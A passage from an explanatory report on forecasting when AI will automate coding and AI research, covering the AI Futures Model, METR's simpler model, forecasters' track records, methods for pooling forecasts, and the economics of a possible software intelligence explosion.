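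*t* = *d* × log₂[(*u** − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values are a starting multiplier of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x for AC. The part of the multiplier above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, so AC arrives around the middle of 2028.

The next table changes one input at a time. The alternatives come from Lifland and colleagues' own discussion of the evidence.

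| Change | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The level that counts as AC was the main uncertainty with time horizons, but here raising it from 20x to 32x delays AC by less than four months. The 32x comes from the full AI Futures Model. The authors think the true figure is a little lower, because the model ignores that an AI can do coding tasks even if it is less efficient at them than people. Present uplift matters much more, because each halving of uplift minus one (for example, from 2x to 1.5x) delays AC by one doubling time.

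There is little evidence about present uplift, and it is biased in opposite directions. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4x, but people who build an AI probably overrate it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research and development, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a judgement between these numbers. If the staff survey were right, AC would arrive in September 2027.

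The growth rate depends even more on the staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey followed the arrival of Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it again, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression is that growth has been slower. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same factor in every survey, the doubling time would not change. But the first gain is so small that an error in it matters. If the first uplift had really been 1.5x, the doubling time before any correction would have been 2.7 months.

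### The AI Futures Model

Unlike the three-input calculation, the full AI Futures Model lets the growth rate change, because AI that speeds up coding also speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The model calculates effective compute year by year from inputs that include projections of computing power and human labour, estimates of how much each contributes to research, and assumptions about how automation spreads through coding tasks. An author gives a range for each uncertain parameter, and the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The forecast probability of reaching AC by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then.

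One of the model's inputs is the effective compute required for an AC, and since August there have been three ways to set it.

- **Time horizon.** An author chooses the horizon that would count as AC and a growth curve for getting there.
- **Uplift.** The author enters present uplift and the speed at which it is growing. These fix the shape of the automation curve, and the level for AC can be read off it.
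- **Revenue.** The author guesses the yearly revenue of the leading AI company at the moment it achieves AC.

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by 15 points a year in August. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but the authors expect this growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

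Each author then weights the three methods, and the model combines the results into one distribution. Uplift gets the most weight. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the three methods gave him almost the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods share the projections of compute and labour, and the same person guessed the parameters for each. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

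They also adjust the output by hand. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident, so he published 60% and 80% instead.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his model because the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, is hard to understand and easy to disturb. His has eight. It forecasts the fraction *f* of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, and it rests on two equations. The first gives the growth of software efficiency *S*, the gain from better algorithms:

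*S*′(*t*) = [*L* / (1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. Dividing *L* by 1 − *f* assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. When AI handles half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power add to research output, and β determines how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. If β is 0.5, software that is 100 times as efficient needs ten times the research output to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

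Automation depends in turn on effective compute, *C* × *S*:

*f* = σ(*v* × [log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*])

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how fast extra capability turns into automation.

A calculation by hand shows roughly where the date comes from. Kwa starts in January 2026 with AI able to do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, software efficiency growing fivefold a year, and computing power growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 13-fold a year. With the middle of his ranges for *f* and 1/*v*, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. Kwa's simulations, which also include slower growth in computing power after 2029 and the feedback from automation, have a median in 2032.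 (He gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.)

The result is fairly stable. With β at 0.9, close to the top of its range, the median moves only to 2034. Changing the automation assumption alone moves it to 2036 only if AI needs more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls his parameter values educated guesses, so he puts little weight on the exact year.

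The two models differ in these assumptions:

| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI take over all of the work? | Yes, all coding | No, it only approaches 100% |
| Can progress on easy tasks make up for slow ones? | Slightly | Not at all |
| Can horizons grow faster than exponentially? | Yes | Horizons play no part |
| Is research taste a separate skill? | Yes | No |
| With fixed staff and unlimited computing power, is progress unlimited? | No | Yes |

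Kwa chose most of these simplifications to make his date later, and only the one in the last row makes it earlier. The models also have different endpoints. In Kwa's model, automating a fraction *f* of tasks speeds up labour by 1/(1 − *f*), so Kokotajlo's 20x for AC corresponds to 95% automation, and 100x corresponds to 99%. By the same hand calculation, going from 95% to 99% takes nearly two years. This comparison is loose because Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding and Kwa's fraction covers all AI research, but it suggests that Kwa's 2032 is roughly consistent with a date around 2030 for AC.

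### How the authors' dates have moved

AI Futures Project released the model on 31 December 2025, when Kokotajlo's median date for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030.

The April change came almost entirely from new evidence and the authors' reading of it, and the structure of the forecasting model stayed the same. METR had measured three new models and switched to its larger set of tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for AC, which made his date about six months earlier by the arithmetic above. He based that change on his judgement of one impressive model, not on a measurement.

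In August, by contrast, the authors mainly changed how they calculate the dates. They added the uplift and revenue methods, corrected an approximation that had ignored how much AI was already speeding up research, and began to simulate the training of new models explicitly. The dates became only slightly earlier. The added training step mostly affects what happens after AC. New data played a smaller part, although unpublished results on AI's research taste led Lifland to expect that skill to improve faster.

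Lifland and colleagues also clarified what the dates mean. Their supplementary notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the authors had given this little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. Since August, all of the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowing. These conditional forecasts give earlier dates than unconditional ones would. For example, a forecaster who gives AC a 50% chance by mid-2028 under this assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would rule it out, would give it a 35% chance overall.

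### The November revision

Less than three months later, the authors changed their forecasts again, by much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecasts a milestone beyond AC called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with a SAR would hardly need human programmers, so AC should come no later.

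The main cause was one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined test score before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold acceleration. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed was due to AI. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original 1 gives 1.72, which matches the 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration that Lifland and colleagues use.

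Accelerating research 1.7-fold requires far more than making staff work 1.7 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. With the middle values in Kwa's model, doubling labour raises research output by only about 16%, so a 1.7-fold increase in output through labour alone would take about twelve times as much labour. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4%.

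The authors then calculated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

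The last method gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation. When the authors also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date became later. These methods rely heavily on recent data about Anthropic, so they could agree and still be wrong if that data is wrong. The authors say that they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes, though they think any mistakes are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

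Outsiders cannot check the evidence properly. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed material on this point. The 80% share is an acknowledged guess. The measured acceleration also depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of its test questions, and 凤凰网 reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold under different assumptions. At the bottom of that range, with the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by only about 8%, and the August forecasts would need little revision.

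## How much weight each kind of forecast deserves

The LEAP experts expect AGI around 2050 if it comes at all, and the AI Futures Project expects automated AI researchers in 2027. Nobody can check either date yet, but many of the same people also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that we can compare with what happened.

### The record so far

In October 2026 Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had been too slow by the widest margin, AI experts had been too slow by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too fast. The table combines some of his examples with the panel's medians.

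| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 (experts), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
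| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd was more optimistic about both than most of the panel. The groups' forecasts for the time horizon barely differed, though, and the superforecasters gave the highest figure. The general direction of the errors is therefore clearer than the ranking of the groups.

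The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast, AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 round put such a result in 2050, so the forecast had moved about four years later by the 2024 survey.

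Other forecasters did better, though not by much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a median probability of 60% that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. The median forecast from the 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs, and the critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

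Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress this much. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers about right overall.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated, measurable predictions, so its authors could compare the pace of real events with the pace of their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on time. At 65%, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 months in reality.

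The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 in the same way gives a forecast of 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. But the 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averages over single predictions gave 75% (mean) or 84% (median).

By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They also listed what the scenario had got wrong. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American company is secure against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. They thought neither had happened. Their largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, since the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no rise. They had also started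 with too high an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research.

In November, one measure moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven acceleration METR reported at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. METR estimates the total speed-up only roughly, at about twofold, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold.

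Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked, but its authors graded themselves, and a single percentage doesn't show the pattern in their errors. They were nearly right about the technology but much less accurate about how governments and the public would react to it, and a date for loss of control depends on both.

### How far a short record reaches

Several of Todd's forecasts were too slow because of the same two mistakes, so his misses are fewer separate pieces of evidence than they look. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who had guessed right about the 2024 trend would have done well on most of his questions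 without knowing anything else.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored another group that did well on some of the same material. It had 421 people, most of whom found the survey through social media and an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. They were 7 points too high on a software benchmark, and 13 and 20 points too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. They expected three AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold.

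Half of these people expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They forecast benchmark scores about as well as the other half, which suggests that accuracy on benchmarks is not a guide to AGI dates. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. This makes sense, because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks show about progress towards AGI.

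The forecasting record is probably most informative about the nearest milestones. An Automated Coder mostly needs the kinds of skill that benchmarks already cover. LEAP's AGI also requires a low price, competence in every non-physical occupation and a panel majority, and the past 18 months hardly tested those requirements. They did test some economic forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

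### The case for each group

Superforecasters have the best-documented skill, and most have little to gain from any particular answer. But they earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, where expecting little change is often correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 forecasting tournament and found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues", partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. In their favour, superforecasters have since revised their views of AI more than anyone else on the LEAP panel.

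Their skill may also be weaker on unusual questions. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional ones. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, and a date for AGI "if nobody slows development" is a conditional forecast.

AI researchers understand how the systems work and what might stop them improving. Besides self-selection, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another problem with their forecasts, a "moving horizon" in which AGI tends to be 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks. The evidence is a limited set of old predictions, but recent medians fit the pattern. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years away, and LEAP's conditional date of 2050 is 24 years from 2026. But the researchers'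 date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which would not have happened if they always said "about 20 years".

Modellers publish their assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the forecast changes, but the assumptions may still be wrong. Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration his group now believes in. People who build AGI models also tend to think already that AGI is close, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, which gives it a reason to favour early dates. The best reply is that the group lengthened its forecasts in 2025, when the evidence pointed that way, even though later dates did not help its campaign.

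Company leaders see models before anyone else, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were company leaders' predictions of what would happen by the end of 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which would make such a forecast nearly right.

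Applying that rule to AGI means multiplying the leaders' intervals by one to three. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Amodei in January 2025 as expecting powerful AI within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expecting AGI in probably three to five. The adjusted ranges are 2027 to 2034 for Amodei and 2028 to 2040 for Hassabis. This large correction assumes that an error measured over months stays proportional over years.

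The companies' spending on AI infrastructure, over $300 billion a year, cannot confirm their leaders' forecasts, because the same people are behind both. Some people still give the spending more weight than the forecasts, but a company may spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will build AGI first.

### Combining forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 7%. The plain average is (60 + 7) ÷ 2 = 33.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. A 60% chance has odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5, and a 7% chance has odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075. The square root of 1.5 × 0.075 is 0.336, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.336 ÷ 1.336, or about 25%.

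The plain average is right if one of the two forecasters is right and you have no idea which. The chance is then equally likely to be 60% or 7%, which averages to 33.5%. The geometric mean of the odds suits forecasters who read the same kind of evidence and each make some error, since errors of judgement are easier to cancel on a scale of odds. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on news before or after their forecasts are pooled. If both learn something that triples the odds, they move to 82% and 18%, which pool to 50%, the same as tripling the pooled odds directly. The plain average gives 50% if they update first, but 60% if they pool first.

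One overconfident forecaster can dominate the geometric mean. If the second forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 7%, the result would fall to under 4%, while the plain average would still be 30%. An answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, which is why Adamczewski could not use this method on the AI Impacts data. The plain average seems safer for AGI dates, because people disagree about the fundamentals and many answers are extreme.

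Neither rule helps if the pool contains too many bad forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

### Forecasts that share evidence

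*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes surveys, prediction markets and models as independent methods, and treats their shared move towards earlier dates as a reason for some confidence. The methods differ, but the people using them read much of the same evidence. AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved by about a year and a half when METR measured new models early in 2026. In November, a single METR report was the largest influence on the whole group. LEAP also showed its panelists METR's figures.

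Counting shared evidence twice can distort a forecast badly. Suppose two people both start at 30%, and each moves to 60% after seeing some evidence. Each person's odds have risen from 0.43 to 1.5, a factor of 3.5. If they saw unrelated evidence, someone who trusts both should apply the factor twice, which gives odds of 5.25, or 84%. If both read the same METR report, that person should apply the factor only once, which gives 60%.

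With more forecasters, a standard formula gives a rough sense of how much information they add. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between published AGI forecasts, but a reader who finds five of them citing METR's time horizons should treat them as closer to one forecast than to five.

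### A procedure for readers

A reader can combine the published dates in four steps, shown here for the chance that AI will match top professionals at non-physical work by 2039.

1. **Match the definitions and deadlines.** LEAP's AGI has requirements beyond skill that TED-AI lacks, so LEAP's date should be somewhat later even if everyone agrees about the technology. Deadlines matter as much. LEAP's 60% for a Millennium problem covers the years to 2040 and Todd's 7% only those to 2027, so averaging them would mean nothing.
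2. **Remove the conditions.** For LEAP's experts, the unconditional chance by 2039 is about 20%, not 25%. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and on that assumption its members give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Their figure for 2039 would be higher, say 90%. A reader who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it would reduce that to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%.
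3. **Weight by the relevant record.** Trend lines and modellers deserve more weight on coding and research skills over the next year or two, and the cautious majority deserves more on economic effects. Nobody has a record on AGI itself, so no group should get nearly all the weight. Giving the modellers a quarter of it produces 33%, half produces 46%, and three quarters produces 59%.
4. **Keep the spread.** Averaging the two groups' median years would give a date around the early 2040s, which neither group thinks especially likely. A range of 33% to 59% by 2039 is more honest, and even that leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. In the LEAP data, this accounts for about half of the total variation, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other half. A range based only on the experts' best guesses would be about 30% too narrow.

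## From automated coding to superintelligence: how long the interval may be

An Automated Coder (AC) takes over the programming at an AI company but may still choose experiments badly, and superintelligence requires far more than programming and choosing experiments well. The takeoff from AC to superintelligence could last months or decades, depending mostly on whether AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate and on what limits that acceleration.

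### The feedback loop

The loop begins when AI systems do part of the research at an AI company. Their work yields better algorithms, which let the company run more copies of its AI on the same chips or train a more capable one. Either way, the company has more research labour for the next round. If this loop makes AI progress accelerate without more hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. AI could speed up hardware progress too, but chip factories take years to build, while a company can put an improved AI to work almost at once.

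Automation could greatly increase the labour available for AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's day of work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models do.

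In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the extra labour from better machines may not make up for it.

### The equation behind most estimates

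Most models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general:

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × (*E*^(1 − α) × *L*^α)^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The other symbols are:

- *A* is algorithmic quality, or how much the software gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- *E* is experimental compute, the computing power available for testing ideas.
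- *L* is research labour, human or AI.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour in research effort, and 1 − α is the weight of experiments.
- λ is the effect of extra effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement. Below 1, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. *E* is then fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality:

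(*dA/dt*) / *A* ∝ *A*^(αλ − β)

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the one before, so as algorithms improve, growth speeds up if αλ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which progress accelerates. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI, and leave out experiments, which amounts to setting α to 1. The exponent αλ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

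In a fading case, λ and β are the same but labour has a weight of only one third. This makes αλ 0.47, well below β, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the last. The table compares both cases with one in which the forces balance.

| Weight of labour (α) | αλ − β | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 0.72 | 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
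| 0.33 | −0.54 | 6.6 months | 7.6 years | 23 years |

Nine doublings are a 512-fold improvement. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is nine doublings beyond AC, but the time needed to cover any fixed distance depends heavily on α.

The 17-month figure also depends on the size of λ and β, not only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is unusual, because most economists assume it is at most 1. Halving both numbers leaves the ratio unchanged, so progress still accelerates, but reaching ten times the original pace takes 17 doublings and about 32 months.

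The 23-year estimate, however, assumes that the company never buys another chip. In METR's simpler model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If all the company's computing power kept growing at that rate, the growth rate of *A* in the fading case would settle at λ*g* ÷ (β − αλ) instead of fading, where *g* is the growth rate of computing power (the natural logarithm of 2.6, or 0.96). *A* would then double every 3.4 months, and the nine doublings would take about three years. So even if a shortage of experiments prevents a software intelligence explosion, takeoff can still be fairly short as long as hardware keeps growing.

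### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort or *r*, shows how many times algorithmic quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Since progress accelerates when αλ is greater than β, the weight of labour has to exceed 1/*r*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of *r*, including these:

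| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range | Weight of labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Over 0.53 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Over 0.79 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | No weight is enough |

The first two come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They also estimate labour's weight, which should equal its share of research spending if a company spends its money efficiently. They put computing power's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour, too little for any row of the table. METR's model uses a share between 12% and 35%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for technology as a whole, because salaries make up about 70% of research spending in general. At 0.7, the central estimate for language models would pass and the other two would fail.

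The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but this misses some of the effort behind language models, which borrowed important ideas from computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have depended on that growth. If so, the estimates are too high. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

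### Can AI labour replace experiments?

The compute-bottleneck objection is that experiments need computing power, which no amount of thinking can replace. Somebody still has to test a new training method on a large model, however many AI researchers have discussed it.

The standard equation partly allows for this, but it sets no ceiling on research effort. With experiments fixed, a millionfold increase in labour still multiplies research effort by 100 if α is one third. The equation assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the other cases in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace experiments, and progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, and progress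 could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

But a cap can be high. Suppose that labour and experiments have equal weights and σ is 0.83. Research effort is then

[½ × *E*^(−0.2) + ½ × *L*^(−0.2)]^(−5)

Starting from *E* = *L* = 1, effort is 1. As *L* grows without limit, its term approaches zero and effort approaches 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise gives a maximum speed-up of about 30 for this degree of substitution. At that speed, a year of software progress would take about 12 days. With σ at 0.67, the same formula gives a maximum of only 4. The AI Futures Model's median assumption allows slightly more substitution than the first case, and with equal weights would allow a speed-up of about 100.

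Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, it must be a good substitute for labour. From 27 company-years of data on headcount, pay, chip rental prices and training runs, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make the bottleneck unimportant.

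A second estimate changed only the measure of compute, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford to run near the size of the largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

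We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

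Much of the dispute therefore concerns how big an experiment has to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company with fixed hardware could keep running more of them. This argument holds if experiments on small models remain informative. If each experiment needs a fixed fraction of a frontier training run's computing power, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, but some methods, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, give large gains only at large scale.

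AI might also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 as a researcher in four settings: low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and a separate setup, ReAct-Super-Think, which also used maximum effort. The gains from its research, expressed as a multiple of computing power, rose as it reasoned more. In the ReAct-Super-Think runs, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early. This is some evidence that extra thinking can replace some experiments, though four settings of one model do not show how many.

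### More researchers or better ones

The standard equation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

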